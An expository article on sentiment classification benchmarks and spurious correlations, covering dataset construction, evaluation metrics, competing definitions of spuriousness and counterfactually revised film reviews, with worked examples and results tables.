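# Adversarial data collection and spurious correlations in sentiment benchmarks

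## Sentiment classification and the review datasets that test it

Sentiment classification assigns a text a label, such as positive, negative or neutral, according to the opinion it conveys. Companies use it to sort customer reviews and track what people write about their products. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe it as an early success for language technology but note that models with outstanding benchmark results still fall short in real use. They introduced an English dataset of the same name, for which they sought out sentences that strong classifiers mislabel. A classifier can label about nine in ten reviews correctly and still fail on short, plain sentences that most people read easily.

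Two-label sentiment classification allows only positive and negative. That suits a review whose author loved or hated a film, but many sentences express no opinion. Potts and colleagues gave their annotators the example "The book is 972 pages long", which a two-label classifier must still label positive or negative. The three-label form adds neutral for such cases, but it has no label for sentences that balance praise and complaint, such as "The waiting room is drab but the examination rooms are cheery enough". Potts and colleagues let annotators mark these sentences as mixed, an option that the standard review datasets lack. Some datasets use five labels, from very negative to very positive.

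To build a classifier, researchers divide a collection of labeled texts into a training set, a test set and usually a smaller development set. During training, a program gradually adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that its predictions on the training set come closer to the known labels. Researchers use the development set to choose settings, such as when to stop training. They then run the finished model on the test set, whose labels were not used in training, and report how often its predictions are correct. A static benchmark is a fixed dataset with a fixed test set that researchers reuse to compare models.

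A test set can expose a model that has only memorised its training texts, but it is much less able to expose one that relies on irrelevant patterns if both sets come from the same source. A random split spreads these patterns across both sets, so a model that learns them in training also scores better on the test. In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011), Maas, Daly and colleagues found such patterns in a collection of 2,000 film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee released in 2004. The collection had more than one review for 406 films, which accounted for 1,299 of the reviews, and for 249 of those films all the reviews had the same label. About half the reviews in each test portion matched a training review in both film and label. A model could therefore do well by linking character names or plot words to a label, though the paper did not show that any model had done so.

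### The standard datasets

The IMDB dataset, named after the Internet Movie Database, contains 50,000 reviews, half for training and half for testing, with at most 30 reviews of any film. No film appears in both halves, so a model can't use film-specific words as a shortcut on the test set. But both halves come from one website and from reviewers with strong opinions, so a model can still use whatever else those reviews have in common.

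The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of 11,855 single sentences from film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, used a parser to break the sentences into 215,154 grammatical phrases and had three crowdworkers rate each one. The Yelp and Amazon sets are far larger. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) constructed the commonly used versions in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, drawing the Amazon set from 34,686,770 customer reviews written over 18 years.

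| Dataset | Texts | Training / test size | Average length in words | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | whole film reviews | 25,000 / 25,000 | 230 | reviewer's score out of 10 |
| SST (five labels) | single sentences from film reviews | 8,544 / 2,210 | 17 | three readers |
| Yelp (five stars) | reviews of restaurants and other businesses | 650,000 / 50,000 | 155 | reviewer's stars |
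| Amazon (five stars) | product reviews | 3,000,000 / 650,000 | 91 | reviewer's stars |

The SST length comes from *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) and the other lengths from *Deep Learning-based Sentiment Classification* (2023). Another survey, *A Survey on Text Classification* (2020), gives a length of 294 for IMDB, perhaps because it splits the text into words differently. Yelp, Amazon and SST also exist in two-label versions, and the two-label SST has 6,920 training and 1,821 test sentences. Although these datasets are old, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) lists all four among the benchmarks that are still central to evaluation.

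The labels in the IMDB, Yelp and Amazon datasets come from reviewers' own ratings rather than hand labelling, which is why these sets can be so large. Maas and colleagues counted IMDB scores of 4 or less as negative and 7 or more as positive, and left out everything between. The two-label Amazon set similarly omits three-star reviews, some of which are not obviously negative or positive, as Zhang and LeCun (2015) note in *Text Understanding from Scratch*. Leaving out the doubtful cases makes both sets easier to classify than real reviews in general. To obtain three labels, Potts and colleagues treated one and two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four and five as positive. The Yelp training set has 130,000 reviews for each star rating, so this gives 260,000 positive, 260,000 negative and 130,000 neutral reviews.

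A three-star review is a poor example of neutrality. A diner who loved the food and resented the service may give three stars, and so may one who cannot decide what to think. Both reviews are full of opinion. Potts and colleagues argue that the middle rating combines neutral, mixed and uncertain sentiment. A sentence that states a book's page count conveys no opinion, but few reviews contain only such sentences.

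A rating also applies to the review as a whole and may not fit any one part of it. Before SST, each Rotten Tomatoes sentence was labeled according to whether the website had marked the full review "fresh" or "rotten". In their *Supplementary Material*, Socher and colleagues give an example that few readers would take as praise, though the site marked it fresh because the full review awarded three stars out of five: "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." For SST, they asked readers to rate each phrase out of context on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST labels therefore reflect the sentiment readers perceive, which may differ from what the writer meant, and readers who are unsure are likely to leave the slider near the middle.

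### Types of model

The bag-of-words classifier is the oldest type still used for comparison. It ignores word order, learns a weight for each word, and labels a text by combining the weights of the words in it. This works well on long reviews, and Maas and colleagues reached about 88% accuracy on IMDB with such a model. Socher and colleagues attribute this kind of success to a few words with strong sentiment, such as "awesome", and report that accuracy on single sentences had stayed at or below 80% for several years, even with only two labels. Word order matters more in a single sentence. In a small test, Socher and colleagues negated 21 positive sentences and checked whether each model's prediction switched to negative. A classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words got 4 right, while their own network, which combined words along the grammatical structure of the sentence, got 15.

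A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a text one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word, so word order can affect the result. BERT and RoBERTa are larger networks that their developers first trained to predict missing words in large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune them by continuing the training on labelled examples of the task. A prompted large language model can work without labelled examples. The user writes an instruction that lists the permitted labels, adds the text, and either takes the model's written answer or compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven such models on five datasets, including the five-label SST. They cite evidence that smaller fine-tuned classifiers often still do better, but describe the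 gap as shrinking.

Accuracy on two-label film reviews has little room left to improve. *LAMP* (2025) reports that four large language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached between 92% and 96% accuracy on IMDB without any labelled examples. IMDB had been public for 14 years by then, so these models may have trained on some of its reviews. Accuracy can be much lower with three labels. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model with a basic prompt reached 91% accuracy on two-label SST and 62% on SB10k, a three-label set. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on SB10k to 72%. However, SB10k consists of German tweets, so the extra label is not the only difference between the two tests.

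### Accuracy, macro F1 and chance

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the model predicts the right label. It can hide a weak class. Suppose that a test set contains 100 reviews, 20 for each star rating. After conversion to three labels it has 40 positive, 40 negative and 20 neutral reviews. An invented classifier produces these predictions:

| True label | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Predicted neutral | Total |
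|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 36 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Negative | 2 | 36 | 2 | 40 |
| Neutral | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 10 | 100 |

The classifier is right 36 + 36 + 6 = 78 times, which gives an accuracy of 78%. To see how it does on each class, one needs two further quantities. Precision is the share of the predictions of a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the texts in that class that the model finds. For the positive class, precision is 36/45 = 0.80 and recall is 36/40 = 0.90. F1 combines the two:

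F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.847 for both the positive and negative classes. For the neutral class, precision is 6/10 and recall is only 6/20, so F1 is 0.40. Macro F1 is the average over the three classes, (0.847 + 0.847 + 0.400) / 3 = 0.698, which most papers would print as 69.8. Because each class counts equally, however few texts it has, the low neutral score pulls macro F1 about eight points below accuracy.

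Real classifiers show the same imbalance. Potts and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on all four datasets and a small set of customer reviews. On Yelp test reviews, its F1 was 90.5 for positive, 89.1 for negative and 59.4 for neutral, with a macro F1 of 79.7. On SST, its neutral F1 was only 43.5. They attribute the low neutral scores to the mix of texts that receive a middle rating.

The lower reference point for any of these scores is chance. A model that picks one of three labels at random is right about a third of the time. If the test set has equally many texts for each label, about a third of the texts the model gives a label really have that label, and it finds about a third of all the texts that do. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore about one third for every class, and macro F1 is about 33. A model that always answers "positive" also has an accuracy of 33% on such a set, but its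 macro F1 is only about 17, because F1 is 0.5 for the positive class and zero for the others. On IMDB, which has two balanced labels, chance accuracy is 50%.

The RoBERTa classifier scored well above chance on Yelp, with a macro F1 of almost 80, but it labelled the Yelp sentence "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" as negative, where four of five annotators chose positive. Potts and colleagues trained a second RoBERTa classifier partly on sentences they had gathered to challenge the first. It labelled "This concept is really cool in name only" as positive, where three of five annotators chose negative, and "Wow, it'd be super cool if you could join us" as positive, where four of five chose neutral. Reviewers presumably write "mistaken" more often in complaints and "cool" more often in praise. A classifier that depended heavily on such words would make errors like these and still score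 well on ordinary reviews. Three errors do not establish that these classifiers depended on such words, and a higher score on Yelp would not rule it out.

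## What makes a textual cue spurious

"Cool" and "mistaken" bear on sentiment, but in those examples the rest of the sentence changed what they conveyed. A director's name expresses no opinion, though it may appear mostly in favourable reviews. Researchers have called both cases "spurious correlations", and much of the disagreement over the term comes from treating the two alike.

A cue is any feature of a text, such as a word or the text's length, that a model could use to predict the label. Broadly, a spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in a dataset but does not reflect what determines the label. Attempts to define this more precisely differ on which of four words in film reviews count as spurious cues: "Spielberg", "horror", "amazing" and "not".

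The words "Spielberg", "horror", "amazing" and "not" can all correlate with a sentiment label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a bag-of-words classifier on sentences from film reviews, and "Spielberg" received a large positive weight. The name of the action star Steven Seagal received a more negative weight than the word "failure". Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained linear classifiers on IMDB reviews and found "horror" among the heavily weighted negative words. "Amazing" appears mostly in praise, and "not" presumably appears more often in complaints.

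In a bag-of-words classifier, word weights also show reliance, meaning that the model's prediction changes because the cue is present. Larger networks have no comparable list of word weights, so researchers need separate tests for reliance. The definitions of spuriousness concern the link between cue and label, regardless of whether a particular model relies on the cue.

### Correlations that fail to hold elsewhere

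Under the most common definition, which is statistical, a correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but not in other data. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 machine learning papers used the term and found that 126 (44%) appealed to this failure to generalise, while 12 (4%) used a causal definition.

"Spielberg" fits the statistical definition well. Wang and Culotta point out that if Spielberg makes a bad film, a classifier that learned to associate his name with praise may label negative reviews of it as positive. "Horror" may lose its negative association on a website for horror fans. But "amazing" could also become unreliable on a forum full of sarcasm, and "not" could become less negative among reviewers who like to call good films "not bad". All four words are therefore spurious relative to some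 collection of reviews, though the collection would have to be more unusual for "amazing" than for "Spielberg".

Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds under every possible distribution of data, so requiring one to hold everywhere would make all correlations spurious. They also found that researchers rarely specify where a correlation should hold. The definition becomes usable once someone names the other data. If those data are reviews from a second website, for example, one can compare the share of reviews containing "horror" that are negative on each site.

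A stable correlation need not be causal, however. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not make the night brighter, but the tide still helps predict how bright the night will be.

### Confounding and the effect of changing a word

Kaushik and colleagues argue that standard statistical learning cannot separate spurious associations from others, because both help a model predict labels. They turn to causality instead, and attribute a spurious association to confounding, such as a common cause of the cue and the label, rather than to any effect of one on the other. Changing only the cue would leave the correct label the same.

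Replacing Spielberg's name with another director's in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves a positive sentence, even though his direction may well make the film better. The film is the common cause of the reviewer's mention of Spielberg and their positive opinion. The same reasoning applies to "horror" if reviewers tend to dislike horror films. When Kaushik and colleagues paid people to flip the sentiment of reviews without making unnecessary changes, the editors left "horror" alone. This suggests they saw it as a genre label, though the word can express an opinion, as in "The dialogue was a horror".

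Replacing "amazing" with "awful" in "the acting was amazing" reverses the sentiment, as does deleting "not" from "not worth seeing". Neither "amazing" nor "not" is therefore spurious in the causal sense, even though a model that relied on either word alone would make mistakes.

Nobody can rewrite every sentence in a large dataset to see what each word does. Wang and Culotta approximated the experiment by searching for pairs of sentences in which different words appeared in similar contexts. They matched "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin", and both came from positive sentences. In contrast, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive while its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", was negative. With labels of +1 and −1, they averaged the difference between each sentence and its match:

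effect of a word = average of (label of the sentence with the word − label of its match)

The "Spielberg" pair contributes 0 and the "refreshing" pair contributes 2. Good matches do not always exist, so Wang and Culotta did not rely on this average alone. They had people judge a few hundred words as genuine or spurious, then trained a second classifier to reproduce those judgements from several properties of the matches. Across their sentiment and toxicity datasets, this classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.82 at ranking words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method therefore still depends on human judgement about which words matter, and it makes a fair number of errors in extending that judgement.

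The causal definition also requires specifying what the "right label" is. Editing an IMDB review cannot change the score its author gave. The definition makes more sense if the right label is the one a reader would give the edited text, as in SST, where readers assign the labels. Eisenstein (2022) notes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the direction of causation is open to dispute, since the writer's opinion may produce the text or the reader may derive the label from it.

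### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter position. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no feature on its own carries information about the label. With two labels, the condition is

P(label is positive | the text contains the word) = 0.5, for every word

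In ordinary film reviews, "amazing" violates this condition, and so does any of the other three words if the reviews containing it are not half positive. Gardner and colleagues reason that a competent reader would not label a review from "amazing" alone, because negation, sarcasm or metaphor could change its meaning. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who wants accurate labels for film reviews, but they are concerned with testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. If single words predict the label, a model can score well on such a test without combining words into meanings.

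They then model biased data collection for such a task. A person draws texts from an unbiased source, where half the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. The person rejects each negative review containing the word with probability r, draws again after each rejection, and keeps everything else.

Suppose that the person draws 1,000 reviews containing "amazing", 500 of each label. All 500 positive reviews survive, along with 500 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews is then

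p = 500 / (500 + 500 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With no rejection, p is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as r approaches 1. Rejecting about 26% of the negative reviews raises p to 0.575. Gardner and colleagues use rejection as a simple stand-in for several influences, including the instructions given to writers and the ordinary habits of reviewers. They do not suggest that people build datasets this way.

To detect such a bias, they use a standard test for a proportion:

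z = (p − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0) / n)

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word, p is the share of them with the label in question, and p0 is the share expected without bias. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. For a word that appears in 400 reviews, 230 of them positive, p is 0.575 and

z = (0.575 − 0.5) / sqrt(0.25 / 400) = 0.075 / 0.025 = 3.0

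If the dataset grows tenfold and the bias stays the same, the word appears in 4,000 reviews, of which 2,300 are positive:

z = 0.075 / sqrt(0.25 / 4,000) = 0.075 / 0.0079 ≈ 9.5

The word predicts the label no better than before, but chance is now a much less plausible explanation for the 7.5-point gap, because the gap stays the same while the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Collecting more data in the same way therefore does not remove the bias, and it pushes more words past any fixed significance threshold.

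That threshold must be high when a researcher tests a whole vocabulary. By chance alone, about one word in 740 would reach a z of 3, or some 38 of the 28,000 words that Gardner and colleagues tested in SNLI. SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing a significance level of 1% by the number of words, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. With two labels, a word in 400 reviews would then need a positive share of about 62% to stand out, but a word in 4,000 reviews would need only 54%. The word at 57.5% would therefore stand out only in the larger collection.

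A high z can therefore come from a strong correlation or from a very common word. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to". A word that appeared in 62,500 reviews would reach a z of 5 if just 51% of those reviews were positive, although guessing from that word would barely improve a model's accuracy.

The test also treats texts as independent, but reviews often are not. Even with IMDB's limit of 30 reviews per film, 400 reviews that mention Spielberg could concern as few as 14 films. A high z for his name might then reflect a few well-liked films.

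### Objections to the single-word standard

Eisenstein objects that Gardner and colleagues' condition doesn't distinguish "Spielberg" from "amazing". He calls a word informative if its presence changes the probability of a label across a dataset, and a label invariant to a word if changing the word in any given text does not change the correct label. He uses a small artificial grammar for sentences such as "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious" to show that neither property determines the other.

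Each sentence has a subject (pizza or sushi), a linking phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective. Only the linking phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment. α sets how strongly the subject and the sentiment are correlated, so that a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2. When α is 0.15, this probability is 57.5%, as in the worked example, so "pizza" is informative, but swapping pizza for sushi never changes the correct label. "Spielberg" is also informative without affecting the label, and Eisenstein regards this as the pattern worth removing.

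Conversely, a word can affect a sentence's sentiment without predicting it on its own. Suppose half of all positive sentences say "is great" and half say "isn't disappointing", while half of all negative sentences say "is disappointing" and half say "isn't great". Neither "isn't" nor "great" then predicts sentiment by itself, so both meet Gardner and colleagues' condition, even though changing either one reverses the sentiment.

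To satisfy the condition, people would have to express half of their praise by denying faults. Suppose instead that 5% of positive sentences and 25% of negative ones use a negation. If the two labels are equally common, only 17% of the sentences with a negation are positive, compared with 79% of those with a positive adjective. Both cues are informative, even though nobody collected the data carelessly. Gardner and colleagues count ordinary word frequencies among their sources of bias, so part of the dispute is over whether normal usage should be called bias.

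Eisenstein's argument also helps connect the causal and statistical definitions. How often people say something tends to vary more across settings than what their words mean. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but much harder to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" to express disapproval. Correlations without a causal basis are therefore more likely to fail on new data. Identifying these correlations takes knowledge of the task that counts of words and labels can't supply, for instance that the names of the actors should not affect the sentiment of a review.

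Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept Gardner and colleagues' reasoning about single words and argue that it must also apply to combinations of words. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the four word pairs without learning what negation does. It would then label "not very good" as positive, because that text contains "very good".

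Dataset builders can try to remove the remaining spurious correlations by balancing pairs of words too, then triples, and so on. If they balance every combination up to the length of the longest text, nothing in the texts predicts the label, so a model has nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance would remove every spurious correlation and keep enough to learn from. They agree that partial balancing can improve generalisation.

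An experiment outside sentiment classification supports their worry about word pairs. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted training examples for natural language inference and duplicate-question detection so that thousands of individual words were split more evenly across the labels. In SNLI, the average deviation from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for single words but rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for a sample of adjacent word pairs. In the duplicate-question data, it fell from 0.154 to 0.047 for single words and rose slightly for pairs.

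Models trained on either reweighted dataset still did better on test examples whose labels matched the usual associations of their words. Serrano and colleagues suggest that word pairs may have carried the original bias into the models. They also mention the limited variety of examples with unusual labels, which reweighting cannot increase.

Dodge and Smith had both worked on *Competency Problems*. In the later paper, they and Serrano apply its claim only to tasks where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. Whether two sentences contradict each other, for example, plainly should not depend on the presence of "cat". They do not include sentiment classification, which avoids the difficulty with "amazing", a word whose meaning matters to sentiment.

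Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether complete balance is desirable. People often have to interpret a text with too little context, and they fall back on what words usually convey. A model that had learned no default sentiment for "amazing" could not do this. But such defaults can also produce confident mistakes. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on two-label SST classified "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, though the surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant. The model had no neutral label, and Schwartz and Stanovsky present the case only as an illustration. They would rather let models decline to answer, or ask for more information, when the context is insufficient.

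These objections weaken the single-word condition more as a definition of spuriousness and a goal for training data than as a guide for designing test sets. If "amazing" is equally common in the positive and negative texts of a test, a model cannot score above chance by using that word alone, whether or not one calls the correlation spurious.

### Irrelevant and insufficient cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) object in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that Gardner and colleagues treat any dependence on a single feature as undesirable. A model should ignore a director's name but use the word "not", because a reader who missed "not" would often get the sentiment wrong. Relying on "not" is a fault only when the model neglects the words around it, for example by predicting a negative label whenever "not" appears.

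To make the difference precise, Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities from the theory of causation. For a cue and a label, averaged over the contexts in which the cue might appear:

- Probability of necessity: in texts that have both the cue and the label, how likely the right label is to change if one replaces the cue with something else that fits.
- Probability of sufficiency: in texts that have neither the cue nor the label, how likely the right label is to become the one in question if one puts the cue in.

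"Spielberg" has a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency close to zero. Replacing the name in a positive review leaves the review positive, and inserting it in a negative review does not make the review positive. But a name can matter when it serves as a standard of comparison. In Joshi and colleagues' example, "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", a different title could change the sentiment. "Not" has a high probability of necessity in a short sentence such as "It is not worth seeing", but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on what it negates.

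Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a cue as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They concede that a strict reading would again make every feature spurious, since context can change the effect of almost any of them. The more useful part of their scheme classifies cues by necessity, separating those with no role in the label from those that help determine it along with other words.

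They tested whether the difference between irrelevant cues and relevant but insufficient ones matters for training, using natural language inference. The irrelevant cue was a pair of exclamation marks added to some examples, and the other was word overlap between the two sentences, which bears on whether one follows from the other but does not determine it. They balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa only on examples with a given cue or only on examples without it, and then tested it on the opposite group. Accuracy was similar in both groups for the exclamation marks but varied widely for word overlap, even though overlap and label were uncorrelated in the training data. Removing information about overlap from the model's internal representation also reduced accuracy considerably, whereas removing information about the exclamation marks did not. A remedy that suits "Spielberg" may therefore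 do harm when applied to "not", although these results don't show how large that harm would be in sentiment classification.

The probability of necessity can make relevant cues look irrelevant in long reviews. A 230-word review usually conveys its opinion through several phrases, so replacing one "amazing" seldom changes the label, and "amazing" could look as irrelevant as "Spielberg". It is safer to call a cue irrelevant only if it has no bearing on sentiment, and insufficient if it bears on sentiment but does not determine it.

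| Cue | Effect of changing only the cue | Text in which its usual label is wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" | none, unless the name serves as a comparison | "Spielberg's new film is dull" | irrelevant |
| "horror" | none where it names the genre | "A superb horror film" | irrelevant |
| "amazing" | can reverse the sentiment of a sentence | "They said it would be amazing, and it was a bore" | insufficient |
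| "not" | often reverses the sentiment of a sentence | "Not a dull moment" | insufficient |

The type depends on how a text uses the word, so "horror" becomes an insufficient cue when a reviewer applies it to the dialogue.

The two types call for different tests. For an irrelevant cue, a researcher can change only the cue and check that the prediction stays the same, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls an invariance test. This does not work for "not", because deleting it should change the prediction. The researcher must instead keep "not" and alter the words around it until its usual label is wrong, but the new words may themselves cause errors. Joshi and colleagues found that this effect can be large when they tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that shared most of their words but where one sentence did not follow from the other. RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of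 such pairs from an ordinary inference dataset, but on only 56.2% of those in a specially built test, which used constructions that are rare in the training data.

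## Tests that flip a review's sentiment or isolate one difficulty

Swapping one director's name for another tests an irrelevant cue without changing a review's sentiment. A more demanding test flips the sentiment and changes little else. For example, an editor can turn praise of a Spielberg film into criticism with a few small edits that keep the director's name, the plot summary and the genre words. A classifier that relies on those cues will tend to predict the original label, which is now wrong.

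### How crowdworkers flipped film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues collected counterfactually revised reviews, which an editor has changed as little as possible to flip the label, for both testing and training. They excluded the longest fifth of the IMDB training reviews, drew 2,500 of the others, half of them positive, and showed each one to two crowdworkers. The workers earned 65 cents per revision, which had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected the revisions and rejected about 2%, which were spam or had kept their old sentiment. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the other 2,440, they picked one revision at random, and they split the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for development and 488 for testing.

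Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| presenting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| suggesting sarcasm | "deep and realistic view" | the same words in scare quotes, with "who are they kidding?" |
| inserting a modifier | "landscape" | "predictable landscape" |
| replacing a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
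| inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| taking a different view | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

Some of these edits barely change the vocabulary. For example, "supposed to be fantastic" keeps the word "fantastic", which is no longer enough to show that the review is positive, but a bag-of-words classifier will probably still count it as praise.

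Two people seldom flipped a review in the same way. Kaushik and colleagues found that, on average, both of a review's editors had changed 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them had changed. The share was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest ones. A long review has many places where an edit can change the sentiment, and a single revision uses only some of them.

### Accuracy on revised reviews

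The researchers then trained several classifiers on different mixtures of original and revised reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) in the table is a bag-of-words classifier, and the Bi-LSTM is an LSTM that processes the text in both directions. Each cell gives accuracy on the 488 original test reviews, then on their revised versions.

| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
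| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revised | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

The SVM trained on 1,700 originals did no better than guessing on the revised reviews, and the Bi-LSTM did only slightly better. BERT lost only about five points of accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT had already been trained on so much other text that the patterns peculiar to film reviews influenced it less.

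Training BERT on 19,000 original reviews instead of 1,700 raised its accuracy by about six points on both the original and revised tests, so the gap between them stayed at about five points. Adding 1,700 revised reviews to the 19,000 originals removed the gap without lowering accuracy on the original test.

The revised reviews are not hard in themselves. An SVM trained on revised reviews labelled 91.2% of the revised test set correctly, while one trained on the same number of original reviews reached 80.0% on the original test set. The editors probably used a narrower range of words than the reviewers did. When they made a negative review positive, the words they added most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing".

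A classifier may score lower on the revised set because it relies on irrelevant cues that the editors left in place, or because it misreads an edit such as "supposed to be fantastic". The overall score doesn't distinguish between these causes. To find out how much the unedited text reveals about the label, Kaushik and colleagues took the original training reviews and deleted every passage that an editor had changed. They trained classifiers on what remained and tested them on complete original reviews. The remaining text is compatible with either label, because it also appears in the revised version, which has the opposite label.

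The SVM nevertheless reached 57.8% on this test and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%. With 488 test reviews, the standard error around the chance level of 50% is about 2.3 points, so neither score is likely to be luck. Something in the untouched text correlates with the label. It may still have some bearing on sentiment, since an editor who reverses the main verdict can leave a mild compliment in place. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing. It may have missed these weak correlations, or the gaps in the training text may have disrupted its training.

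### Training on both versions

Words like "romantic" and "horror" lost their large weights when Kaushik and colleagues trained linear classifiers on both the original and revised reviews instead of just one set. Suppose 100 original reviews contain "horror" and 65 of them are negative. The editors flip each review's sentiment but leave the word in place, so 65 of the 100 revised versions are positive. In the combined set, 100 of the 200 reviews with "horror" are negative, so the word no longer helps predict sentiment.

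The same thing happens to every word editors never touch, including "script", "minutes" and "lives". Words that editors add or remove along with the sentiment, such as "amazing", can still predict the label. Combining the revised reviews with the originals therefore gives the irrelevant words the even split that *Competency Problems* requires of all words, without anyone having to list them beforehand. The revised reviews alone reverse these words' original associations, which helps explain why classifiers trained only on revised reviews did so badly on originals.

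If the combined data weaken spurious correlations, the classifiers should also do better on out-of-domain data, which is test data from a different source. Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 3,400 reviews of which half were revised, to keep the amount of data the same. Naive Bayes is another bag-of-words classifier, and ELMo is an older pretrained network built from LSTMs. Each cell gives accuracy after training on originals only, then accuracy after training on both versions.

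| Test data | SVM | Naive Bayes | ELMo | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 74.7 → 77.1 | 66.9 → 82.6 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 80.0 → 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 → 66.5 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 79.3 → 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 → 87.6 | 77.5 → 89.6 | 82.0 → 87.2 | 78.0 → 86.2 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Accuracy rose in every one of the 15 comparisons except ELMo on Amazon reviews. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points in those comparisons but lost 1.7 points on original IMDB reviews.

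Kaushik and colleagues also caution that revised reviews might be recognisable as such. A classifier could then learn one set of rules for originals and another for revisions, and do well on both tests while still relying on irrelevant cues. They trained BERT to tell the two kinds apart, and it was right 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. High accuracy on the revised test after training on revised reviews is therefore weak evidence that a classifier no longer relies on irrelevant cues. The out-of-domain gains are better evidence, because nobody had revised the Amazon, Twitter or Yelp texts.

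### Why revised training data can fail to help

Results on natural language inference have been less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding revised examples to a small training set improved performance on out-of-domain data, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples helped just as much. Since a revision probably takes a crowdworker about as long to write as a new example, they saw no obvious reason to pay for revisions as training data.

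Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on a linear model, which adds up weighted features as a bag-of-words classifier does. Some features determine the label and others merely correlate with it. If editors change all the determining features, training on both the original and edited texts reduces the weights of the merely correlated features to zero, as intended. But if editors change only some of the determining features, training also reduces the weights of the unchanged determining features to zero.

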